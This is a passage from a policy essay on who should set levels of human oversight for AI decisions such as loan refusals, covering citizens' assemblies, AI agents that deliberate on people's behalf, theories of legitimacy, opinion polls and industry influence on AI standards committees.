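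Voting rules may also favour general wording. Irish jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% could at least live with it. With all 24 voting, five opponents could block a recommendation. Suppose ten jurors wanted a doctor to check every scan that an AI system had read, nine wanted a check on one scan in five, and five wanted no fixed rule. All 24 could accept a recommendation for "human oversight", while either specific rule might fail. Jurors could still pass a compromise figure, because "Live with it" counted in favour, but they would have to propose it and have time to discuss it.

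Organisers could turn several of the conditions into levels by asking one more question. For example, after the forum's participants asked for final approval, organisers could have asked them above what sum of money an agent should need it. Even if the answers had ranged from nothing to several thousand dollars, companies would have learned much more from them than from the word "high-stakes".

### What companies did with earlier public input

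AI companies began consulting the public on a larger scale in 2023, mostly about how chatbots should behave. Meta's forum that year involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Sulots's report for Stanford. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who didn't use chatbots were much less willing to let them be offensive than people who did, but that gaps of this kind generally narrowed during the discussion. Meta does not appear to have publicly attributed any particular product change to the forum.

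In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "public constitution". The rules for Claude 3, the commercial model it released in 2024, included one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. The grants paid for prototypes and didn't directly change a product. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed parts of the document where the two differed, but the company chose which suggestions to adopt. None of the changes set how much say humans should have in decisions about jobs, loans or medical care.

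### AI agents as deliberators

The Swiss members stressed that they had deliberated about AI without using it. Other organisers already use AI. The industry-wide forum used it to run discussions, and the organisers of South Korea's pension event used it in 2026 to write up options. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also tested AI agents that take part in a discussion in a person's place.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents representing individual people could help them contribute to far more discussions than they have time for, and could discuss confidential information that a company or government won't share with the public. Each agent first interviews the person it represents, then exchanges messages with other people's agents. A separate AI system, the "Policy Writer", drafts the group's policy and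 revises it after each round.

The researchers began with 1,000 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. They proposed, among other things, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, much as the forum's participants had suggested. But the agents agreed too easily, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore gave later groups a budget to divide among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data. More money for one priority meant less for another, and real disagreement appeared. The same might well happen in a human assembly that moved from supporting human control in principle to choosing a level of control that required trade-offs.

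A second experiment used 5,947 discussions, again with simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. The researchers measured how close the group's final budget came to the one that the represented person had wanted. If *p* is the share that the person wanted for a priority and *g* is the share that the group gave it, both in per cent, then

similarity = 100 − ½ × (the sum of |*p* − *g*| over the four priorities).

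Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than giving the true ones. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four models from other developers, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Influence therefore depended on things that have nothing to do with the quality of a person's reasons. But with almost 6,000 discussions, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so a talkative agent couldn't necessarily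 dominate a group.

The third experiment involved 746 people from an online panel, with quotas to match the US population. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics in AI safety:

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, after which an agent spoke for them | 6.9 |
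| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The averages in the table come from a comparison of all three processes at the end, in which the agents closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

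In the study's "direct discussion", one person argued with four AI systems and a fifth wrote the policy, which is quite different from a citizens' assembly. One participant complained that it was difficult to keep up with the AI systems. Opinion split evenly when the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but nobody had experienced such a discussion in the study. The study therefore can't show how people would rate agents after taking part in a real assembly.

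AI agents pose a particular problem for an assembly on human control, because its members would be delegating to AI a decision about how much to delegate to it. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, if agents cast all the votes, every decisive coalition would consist of machines. Each agent would represent a person, but that person might have given only a short interview. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs.

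A person who sends an agent instead of taking part also misses a chance to reconsider. Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after an agent had spoken for them, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. The difference is modest, but budgets are easier to compare than experiences. Someone who wants one in twenty of the software's refusals reviewed might think differently after meeting a person it had wrongly turned down, which an agent can't do for her.

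Participants also have an incentive to make their agents more aggressive. Less cooperative agents gained influence in the simulations, and participants whose own agents were less cooperative were more inclined to prefer agents to direct discussion. If this became widely known, people who knew how to instruct an agent would gain an advantage over everyone else, including those least used to AI. Four-fifths of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Organisers could give every agent the same model and word limit, and randomise the speaking order. That would remove some of the advantages, though probably not the one gained by refusing to compromise.

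Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. For a target on human review, agents could interview many thousands of people about the level they want and what they would give up to get it. This would help organisers reach more people, since the Swiss organisers heard from only a tenth of the people they wrote to. Members of an assembly could then study the results, question the people affected, hear the arguments and make the final decision by voting themselves.

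### Official calls for an assembly

Ireland's parliament has come closest to asking for a national assembly on AI. Its Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence first called for one in December 2025, among 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call in its second interim report in June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, a governing party. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly's task as deciding how the country should deal with the changes AI will bring. A question that broad would probably produce more principles, unless parliament added a narrower one about levels of human control.

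The committee can't set up the assembly itself. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained in *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025) that both houses of parliament establish Ireland's citizens' assemblies by resolution. The lower house took up a motion on the committee's first report in February 2026, but neither house appears to have passed a resolution for an assembly on AI.

The government has acted on another of the committee's priorities, a national AI office. It set up the office in summer 2026 to coordinate the EU's AI rules and appointed a seven-member board, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The board includes a former senior civil servant as chair, two academics and two executives who work with AI and data. Ireland has therefore expanded the role of experts while the proposal for an assembly is still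 pending.

In Britain, the call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI came from outside government, in a report that the University of Edinburgh publicised. Belgium's government backed its panel during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU, and the prime minister told the members that it was "up to us to continue the work". This expressed interest but did not bind him to adopt any of their priorities. No government appears to have committed in advance to carrying out an AI assembly's recommendations.

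## Who has the right to set the target, and whose decision people accept

A government might refuse to promise that it will carry out an assembly's recommendations for two different reasons. It may think that forty people chosen by lottery have no right to decide for everyone else (normative legitimacy), or it may fear that voters won't accept what the forty decide (perceived legitimacy). Evidence about one kind of legitimacy does not settle the other. If nine in ten borrowers were happy to let banks decide how many loan refusals a person reviews, that alone would not give banks the right to decide it. A parliament may have the right to set a level even if most borrowers dislike it.

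### Does knowing better give experts the right to decide?

The argument for letting experts set the level of review has three premises.

1. Some levels of human review are better than others.
2. Experts find the better levels more often than other people do.
3. Whoever finds the better levels more often should set the level.
4. So experts should set the level.

According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critical article, many democrats attack arguments of this kind by denying that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. Neither reply works very well for refused loans. A rule that lets a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal is surely worse than some others, and a statistician who has studied lenders' files knows more than most people about how many mistakes reviewers catch. It is less clear that she knows better than others how much worse a wrongful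 refusal is than a bad loan.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the surgeon's skill. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A committee of experts could therefore identify the best level of review and still have no authority to make a lender follow it.

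Estlund thinks a justification for coercion must be acceptable to every point of view except those that deserve no weight, such as a racist's wish to dominate. If knowledge gave authority and one religion were true, its believers could rule over everyone else, including people who doubt it in good faith. Specialists rarely pass Estlund's test on a disputed question. *Authority and Expertise*, a philosophical paper, argues that in practice citizens either have no reason to obey experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody. Banks might trust people who model credit risk, for example, while loan applicants trust lawyers who specialise in discrimination.

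The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to Estlund. Brennan argues that ignorance and irrationality can disqualify people from holding power over others, but he avoids claiming that expertise confers power. On this view, voters who know nothing about automated lending would lose their claim to set the level, but experts would not automatically gain one. Somebody would also have to write the test of competence, and lenders and applicants could disagree about that as reasonably as about the level.

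Estlund thinks the quality of a decision also matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could write five possible levels of review on slips of paper and draw one from a hat. Everyone would have equal influence, but few people would feel bound by the result. Estlund compares a good political procedure to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials reach the right verdict more often than chance would. Among the procedures that people can generally accept, he wants the one that makes the best decisions. Experts therefore still have much to contribute, since a legislature or an assembly that ignored the evidence on reviewers' mistakes might choose no better than a random draw would.

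### Equal votes and a technical rule

The argument for legislatures starts from equality.

1. A body may set a binding level only if everyone whom the rule binds has an equal say in what the body decides.
2. Elections give people an equal say in what a legislature decides.
3. Standards committees and panels chosen by lottery do not.
4. So, of these bodies, only a legislature may set the level.

*Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI development, partly supports this. It argues that participation is a poor way to settle values that democratic institutions and laws should codify, and that coercive law enforcement needs stronger forms of legitimacy. A rule with penalties for lenders would seem to need that stronger legitimacy.

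The premise about elections is the weak one. A voter's single vote covers taxes, schools, hospitals and everything else the legislature does. To punish a legislator for a bad level of review, a voter would have to learn that the rule exists, judge whether it is strict, find out who supported it, and care about it more than other issues. In Colorado, even an attentive voter could not have told from the legislature's vote in May 2026 how many refused applicants would get a review, because the attorney general had not yet written the rules on what was "commercially reasonable". Foreign residents usually cannot vote in national elections, though a bank's software can refuse them too.

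Voters don't have to follow every rule, because campaigners, journalists and opposition parties can alert them to problems. This works best for visible failures, such as a bank that repeatedly confuses one family with another. A level of human control that is slightly too low causes thousands of wrongful refusals, and most of the people affected never learn that a reviewer would have reversed theirs. So although equal votes give a legislature a strong claim to set the level, voters have only a weak check on its choice.

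### Can a sample speak for people who were not there?

Supporters of citizens' assemblies can argue that ordinary elections measure what people think when they have not studied the question.

1. The right level of review is the one the public would choose after studying the question.
2. A fair sample of the public that has studied the question will choose roughly that level.
3. Whoever can find the right level most reliably should set it.
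4. So an assembly should set the level.

The argument for assemblies assumes that a body able to find the right level of human control should also set it, which is almost the same premise as in the argument for experts. An assembly may estimate the public's considered opinion very well, but Estlund could ask its members what makes them boss, just as he asks the experts.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, raises a similar objection. In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that binding decisions by such panels would require everyone else to defer blindly. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, explains that people defer blindly, in her political sense, if they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.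 A borrower who knows nothing about credit software does not defer blindly if she chooses a representative who shares her values and leaves the details to him. But if a lottery chooses the decision-makers, she has no such reason to expect them to share her values.

In South Korea's pension deliberation, 56.0% of participants chose the more generous plan after studying the question. If they mirrored what the whole public would have thought after the same study, a randomly chosen Korean had a 56% chance of agreeing with the result, only slightly better than Lafont's coin toss. If 80% had agreed, people who didn't take part would have had much better reason to expect the decision to match their own considered view. But someone with unusual interests, such as a self-employed borrower whom scoring systems often misjudge, might still expect to be in the minority.

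Lafont accepts a version of this reasoning. The political theorist Robert Goodin put to her the case of a citizen who defers to the majority because, under certain conditions, majority rule gets people their way more often than any other rule. She agrees that this citizen does not defer blindly. But she rejects the defence that deference is fine as long as people authorise a body and can later withdraw its power. By that standard, she replies, people who handed all decisions to a dictator would live in a democracy if they could dismiss him later. She also thinks a majority owes the minority reasons that take its concerns seriously, and a panel's vote alone doesn't provide them.

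Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends government by lottery in *Open Democracy* (2020). In a large society, nearly everyone must leave most lawmaking to others, and elections tend to reserve that role for people with ambition, money and connections. Landemore argues that frequent lotteries would give everyone an equal chance to take part. Her assemblies would also work in public and take outside contributions, and citizens could still propose laws and demand referendums. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) adds that an elected chamber could check laws passed by a randomly selected one, giving the public time to scrutinise them.

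These safeguards answer much of Lafont's objection, but they do so by taking the final decision away from the assembly. If voters can overturn the assembly's chosen level of review in a referendum, they don't have to defer blindly, and the assembly is closer to an adviser. Lafont does not object to assemblies that help the public deliberate. The remaining disagreement is about decisions that nobody challenges. If an assembly chooses to review one refusal in five and nobody demands a referendum, Landemore can treat the opportunity to object as enough, while Lafont would want some sign that the wider public had considered the reasons for the choice.

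### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create injustice. He adds that it has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. He proposes instead to make the existing administration more democratic.

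Himmelreich's criticism covers participation in the design and deployment of AI, but his objections vary in force when applied to setting a level of human control. His objection about legitimacy seems weaker here, because a rule that compels every bank to pay for reviews needs a public mandate, whereas a bank's decision to change the colour of a warning in its software probably doesn't. His objection about duplication is stronger, since Colorado already had a legislature, an elected attorney general and a procedure for public comments. An assembly there would have had to add something they lacked, such as the considered views of people with no stake in lending or campaigning. His warning about blind spots applies to assemblies as well as to looser kinds of participation, because forty members might easily include nobody with an unusual credit history.

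Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics more generally. They argue that eight initially plausible objections rest on misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, addresses the common worry that citizens lack expertise. It argues that residents need power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and can leave technical parameters to experts. That division is hard to apply to refused loans, because whoever sets the share of files to review also decides how many wrongful refusals to tolerate.

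### Participation, procedure and results

Political scientists often ask where a decision's legitimacy comes from rather than which body has it. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence on a decision, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well and how openly officials run the process in between.

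| Source of legitimacy | Test for a rule on refused loans | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (input) | Did the people whom the rule affects influence the level? | Few of them know that anyone is choosing a level |
| Procedure (throughput) | Could outsiders see the drafts, object and get an answer? | An open procedure can still produce a poor rule |
| Results (output) | Does review rescue enough wrongly refused applicants at an acceptable cost? | Somebody has to decide what is enough |

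Experts usually justify their authority by their results. A central bank can defend its independence by pointing to low inflation, because the government has told it what inflation to aim for. A committee that sets a target for human control can't defend itself this way. In the invented example of 1,000 refusals, thirty rescues and twenty bad loans can count as a success or a failure, depending on how someone weighs the two harms. The committee can't gain output legitimacy from these figures until someone with the right to do so has decided how to weigh those harms.

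Schmidt argues that participation and good results can each make up for weakness in the other, but that good procedure does not make up for weakness in either, and bad procedure can damage both. This matters for the European oversight standard, which the Court of Justice would treat as part of EU law once the Commission cited it. If applicants learn that a private committee worked on the standard largely out of public view, they may distrust even a sensible rule. But publishing every draft wouldn't give them a vote, or help them much if reviewers rarely reversed a refusal.

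### How outsiders judge an assembly

Earlier experiments tended to find that reading about a citizens' panel modestly increases trust, perceived fairness or willingness to accept a policy. Most either assumed that the government followed the panel's advice or didn't look at how the government responded. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) varied the government's response in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* ("minipublic" is the general term for citizens' assemblies, juries and similar panels).

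In the experiment, 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, each read invented newspaper reports about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the government asked a panel of fifty randomly selected citizens for advice, the panel recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In two other versions, the government decided without a panel, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups. Respondents then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table compares each panel version with the one in which the government decided after internal discussion.

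| Respondents' judgement | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | +0.64 points | −0.64 points |
| Willing to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust the government in general | No significant difference | −0.24 |

A change of 0.64 points is about a tenth of the scale's full range. When the government adopted one recommendation out of two, respondents were still 0.15 to 0.32 points less supportive, depending on the question, than if it had never asked for any. Consulting experts and interest groups made little difference to the comparison, although the gain in trust on transport was no longer statistically significant. This suggests an ordinary consultation may not produce the same sense of fairness as a panel whose advice the government follows.

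Respondents saw the panel whose proposals were fully adopted as fairer, whether or not they liked the measures. But it did not make people who got the measures they liked least significantly more willing to accept the decision. With a rule on loans, those people might be the lenders facing the highest costs, or applicants who wanted much more review. Transport spending is also an easier subject, because nobody in the experiment had to obey the result. The sample came from a volunteer survey panel with too many men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole population.

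How often governments follow the advice makes a large difference to how fair people think the process is. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 minipublics in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. They also cite a study of 39 participatory processes in Spain, where the shares were roughly 10%, 80% and 10%. If the experiment's effects carried over to real cases, the OECD split would raise perceived fairness by about 0.03 to 0.12 points on average, while the Spanish split would lower it by 0.12 to 0.26. This calculation is crude because it treats all partial adoption alike, whether a government adopts nine proposals out of ten or one out of two. But it suggests that a government that expects to reject much of an assembly's advice could lose support by asking for it.

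Van Dijk and Lefevere also describe an older American experiment that found a similar effect in a game about money. In every case, a decision-maker kept $17 out of $20 and gave the participant $3. Participants who had been able to speak to him beforehand thought him less fair than those who had not.

A panel's membership can also affect how outsiders see it. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in their blog article *How minipublics can help democracy* that people support a minipublic and its outcomes more when they see its members as people like themselves. Reserving places for applicants whom software has turned down might therefore help other refused applicants accept the result. It could also make lenders less likely to accept it, unless they saw some members as sympathetic to them too.

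### Why the polls disagree

Two Pew Research Center reports from 2025 differ on how much Americans trust their government to regulate AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In *How People Around the World View AI*, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Across the 25 countries in the second report, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

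The two American results come from different questions, one about confidence in the government and the other about trust in the United States, which some people may take to include its courts, agencies and states. Pew also surveyed Americans at different times, in August 2024 for the first report and in spring 2025 for the second, after a new president had taken office.

Party loyalty probably matters in 2026 as well. In the opinion piece *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), a policy fellow who also works at IBM, says that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent. He cites another survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than Republicans did, which Rose attributes to Republican control of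 Washington. If he is right, part of the experts' lead could shrink after an election, or come from Republicans instead, so it would be a poor reason to give experts permanent power over the level of review.

The wording and choice of answers matter too. "Independent experts" sounds better than "a committee that includes engineers from AI companies", but the second description is closer to a European standards committee. People may also trust experts to test whether a system works without wanting them to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Neither Pew question offered a citizens' assembly as an answer, so we can't tell from the results whether people would prefer one.

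Respondents can give conflicting answers even within a single survey. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 poll of about 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which respondents preferred that the companies developing AI should regulate it, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Some may have thought that companies should take responsibility but doubted that they would. In October 2026, Frazier (2026) still described the choice of regulator as an open question that polling could only partly settle, when introducing an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

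A more useful poll would describe the same decision to everyone, such as what share of refused loans a person should review, and randomly vary who makes the decision. It could also vary whether respondents get the share they wanted. That would separate trust in the decision-maker from approval of the result, much as Van Dijk and Lefevere did for transport.

### When the setter itself relies on AI

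The argument for experts is that whoever more often finds the better level of human control should set it. If AI systems become better than people at estimating what a rule will do, the same argument could give an AI system the right to decide how much say people keep over AI. Someone who rejects that conclusion could reply that only humans may hold authority, but then the argument for human experts also depends on something other than knowledge.

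A body that sets targets is more likely to become dependent on AI gradually than to hand over the decision. A regulator might use AI to summarise comments, a standards committee to draft a clause, and an assembly to group its members' ideas. Each of these uses may save weeks of work, and none requires a vote to give up control. In a paper on AI and democracy, Giovanola notes that AI already helps cities and citizens' assemblies turn large amounts of public input into usable decisions, but also warns of a gradual democratic decline that "presents itself as convenience and efficiency".

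Setting a target for human control is itself a decision that people can make with more or less help from AI, so the target can apply to the body that sets it. This problem is peculiar to human-control targets. When the EPA sets a limit for fine particles, its choice of software doesn't change what its monitors measure. Suppose that a parliament wanted people to make at least nine in ten important public decisions, a kind of target that no country is known to have. Its staff use an AI system to summarise the evidence and propose three versions of the rule, and members vote for one. People made that decision if human control only means formal authority, but if it also covers agenda control, the system helped to decide by choosing what members could vote for. The parliament would have to pick a definition, and it would have a reason to pick the looser one, because its own work would then meet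 the target.

One safeguard is for target setters to follow the rules they write for others. Under Colorado's act, people who review refusals must consider the primary evidence and not simply accept the system's output. Officials could likewise check an AI summary of public comments against the comments themselves. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a draft rule and 200 of them want a person to review every refusal, but the summary leaves this out. An official who reads 100 comments at random has about a 13% chance of seeing none of the 200. If she reads 300, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

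Reading a sample would catch such an omission, but it wouldn't show whether officials would have considered other options without the system's list. To find that out, a setter could ask a second group to list options from the original evidence without AI and compare the two lists. This would use some of the time and money the AI system was supposed to save, so a setter under pressure might well drop this check first.

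## How industry influences each route

A lender that dislikes a human-review requirement can try to weaken it before anyone adopts it. It might send an engineer to the standards committee, warn the regulator about costs, give money to a legislator's campaign or help pay for a citizens' forum. Some of this helps whoever sets the target, because lenders know things about their software that nobody else does. Showing that such influence has become capture takes a good deal of evidence.

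### What an accusation of capture has to show

According to Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), anyone alleging capture has to define the public interest specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. They also have to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

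Suppose a draft rule required reviewers to read the evidence behind each refused loan, and the final rule lets them rely on a one-line summary. To show that lenders had captured the regulator, critics would have to argue that applicants need the fuller reading, and then find evidence of the lenders' influence, such as letters asking for the change. If the regulator had changed the rule because a trial found that fuller reading caught no more mistakes, lenders would have benefited without capturing the regulator.

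Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter is only a prediction by someone with a possible interest in the matter, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture.

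*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition behind this test "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that have survived challenge in court to define the public interest. That would help more in Colorado, where the second act specifies what a reviewer must do, than with the AI Act, which requires only "effective" oversight.

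Capture can also be partial. In the invented example, reviewers rescue thirty of the fifty applicants whom the lender wrongly refused. If lobbying cut that number to ten, but the rule still did more good than harm, Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. That is a reason to repair the rule rather than repeal it. Capture would be strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, which might happen if reviewers rescued nobody and the rule protected lenders from lawsuits.

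### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others named in colleagues' posts or conference profiles, finding 143 people in total.

| Whom the members represented | Number | Share |
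|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants and companies together, which gives 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four people from Microsoft and four from IBM. The list was incomplete, since the Commission knew of more than 200 experts at the time. Consultants looking for clients may well advertise their membership online more than civil servants do, although the campaigners saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to mention the committee there.

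In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority. A year later, it replied to the EU's ombudsman by citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

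The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants count as independents and none of the 29 others works for a company, 62% of the people on the campaigners' own list come from outside industry. Outsiders can't check this, because the results are on a platform that only participants can open. Even Commission officials with access can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. A reply from CEN and CENELEC, which the Commission attached, mentions the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but gives no breakdown of members.

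National bodies cast the votes, so the total matters less than it seems to. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies, usually for a fee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries make the same point, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home but can choose how hard to argue for it. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the corporate share of the national AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

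Richer organisations can also put more time into the work. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents. An officer on a national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. A bank could pay one of those five to spend months on the clause about reviewers' reaction times, but a debt-advice charity probably couldn't.

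Other members can leave a committee when industry holds too many of its seats. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) describes a Dutch committee on tobacco standards in which the industry held eight of the ten seats. Two public bodies, one for health and one for product safety, left in 2018 after repeatedly losing votes.

The best-documented dispute inside JTC 21 concerned an international standard for managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed, large American technology companies pushed hard for the committee to adopt it. The standard dealt with risks to the organisation using it, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that the standard could have let companies weigh those rights against their own profits.

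This case nearly meets the test for capture. The Act states a public interest, the standard would have moved the rules away from it, and companies pushed for that change. But the attempt failed because other experts resisted and the Commission judged the standard unsuitable. The attempt still delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay.

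Several safeguards address the shortage of money and seats. The EU pays groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part in standards work. On average, the consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000, for work on all subjects, not just AI. These groups have no vote, but they hold some influential posts. For example, the small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management. The groups can also submit a formal opinion on a draft. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, the committee must consider an unfavourable opinion at its first opportunity, usually the next meeting, but may still reject it.

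None of this addresses the problem of seven employees of one company representing seven countries. To address it, the standards bodies could publish members' employers and consultants' clients, and chairs could count all employees of the same company as a single voice when they judge consensus.

### Facts and careers

A regulator usually makes the final decision itself, so companies have no vote, but they can supply the facts it relies on. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture by industry because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to those firms for help.

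The main interview study of this influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who spoke to 17 experts on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, which means influence over the problems and solutions that officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. The study shows which channels they noticed in 2024, before most of the rules on human review existed, but not whether companies changed a particular rule.

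Colorado's attorney general faced a version of the information problem in 2026, because his rules depend on when a review is "commercially reasonable" and lenders know far more than he does about what their reviews cost. A lender that wanted to refuse more requests for review would have a reason to report a high cost. A regulator could rely less on lenders' figures by demanding a random sample of files and timing the reviews itself.

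The prospect of a job in industry can also influence regulators. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the US telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured industry and then became a vice-president at a company it regulated. They consider capture plausible in such cases but not proven, since she might have voted the same way with no job in prospect. A waiting period before officials can join a regulated company would make such jobs less tempting. It might also deter engineers who expect to return to the AI industry, and a regulator that can't hire them will depend even more on what companies tell it.

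### How a trade deal changed a health threshold

Companies and foreign governments can also put pressure on the politicians above an expert body. NICE assesses whether medicines are good value for England's National Health Service. For more than twenty years its standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, a unit of benefit equal to one year of life in full health. In December 2025 the British government agreed, in a deal with the United States, to raise the threshold to £25,000 to £35,000.

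Pulse Today reported that President Trump had threatened to raise tariffs on imported medicines, and that drug companies had abandoned or paused nearly £2 billion of planned investment in Britain that year. Under the deal, British medicines enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) values these exports at £5 billion or more a year.

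Ministers had no power to impose the new figure on NICE, so they changed its regulations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to the consultation. The consultation asked whether NICE should be exempt from its duty to consult when a minister's direction changes its methods, and 76% of respondents disagreed. Many written comments warned of political interference. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it helps determine how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. It limited the power to the threshold, although some respondents wanted ministers to control other parts of NICE's method too. The change took effect on 31 March 2026.

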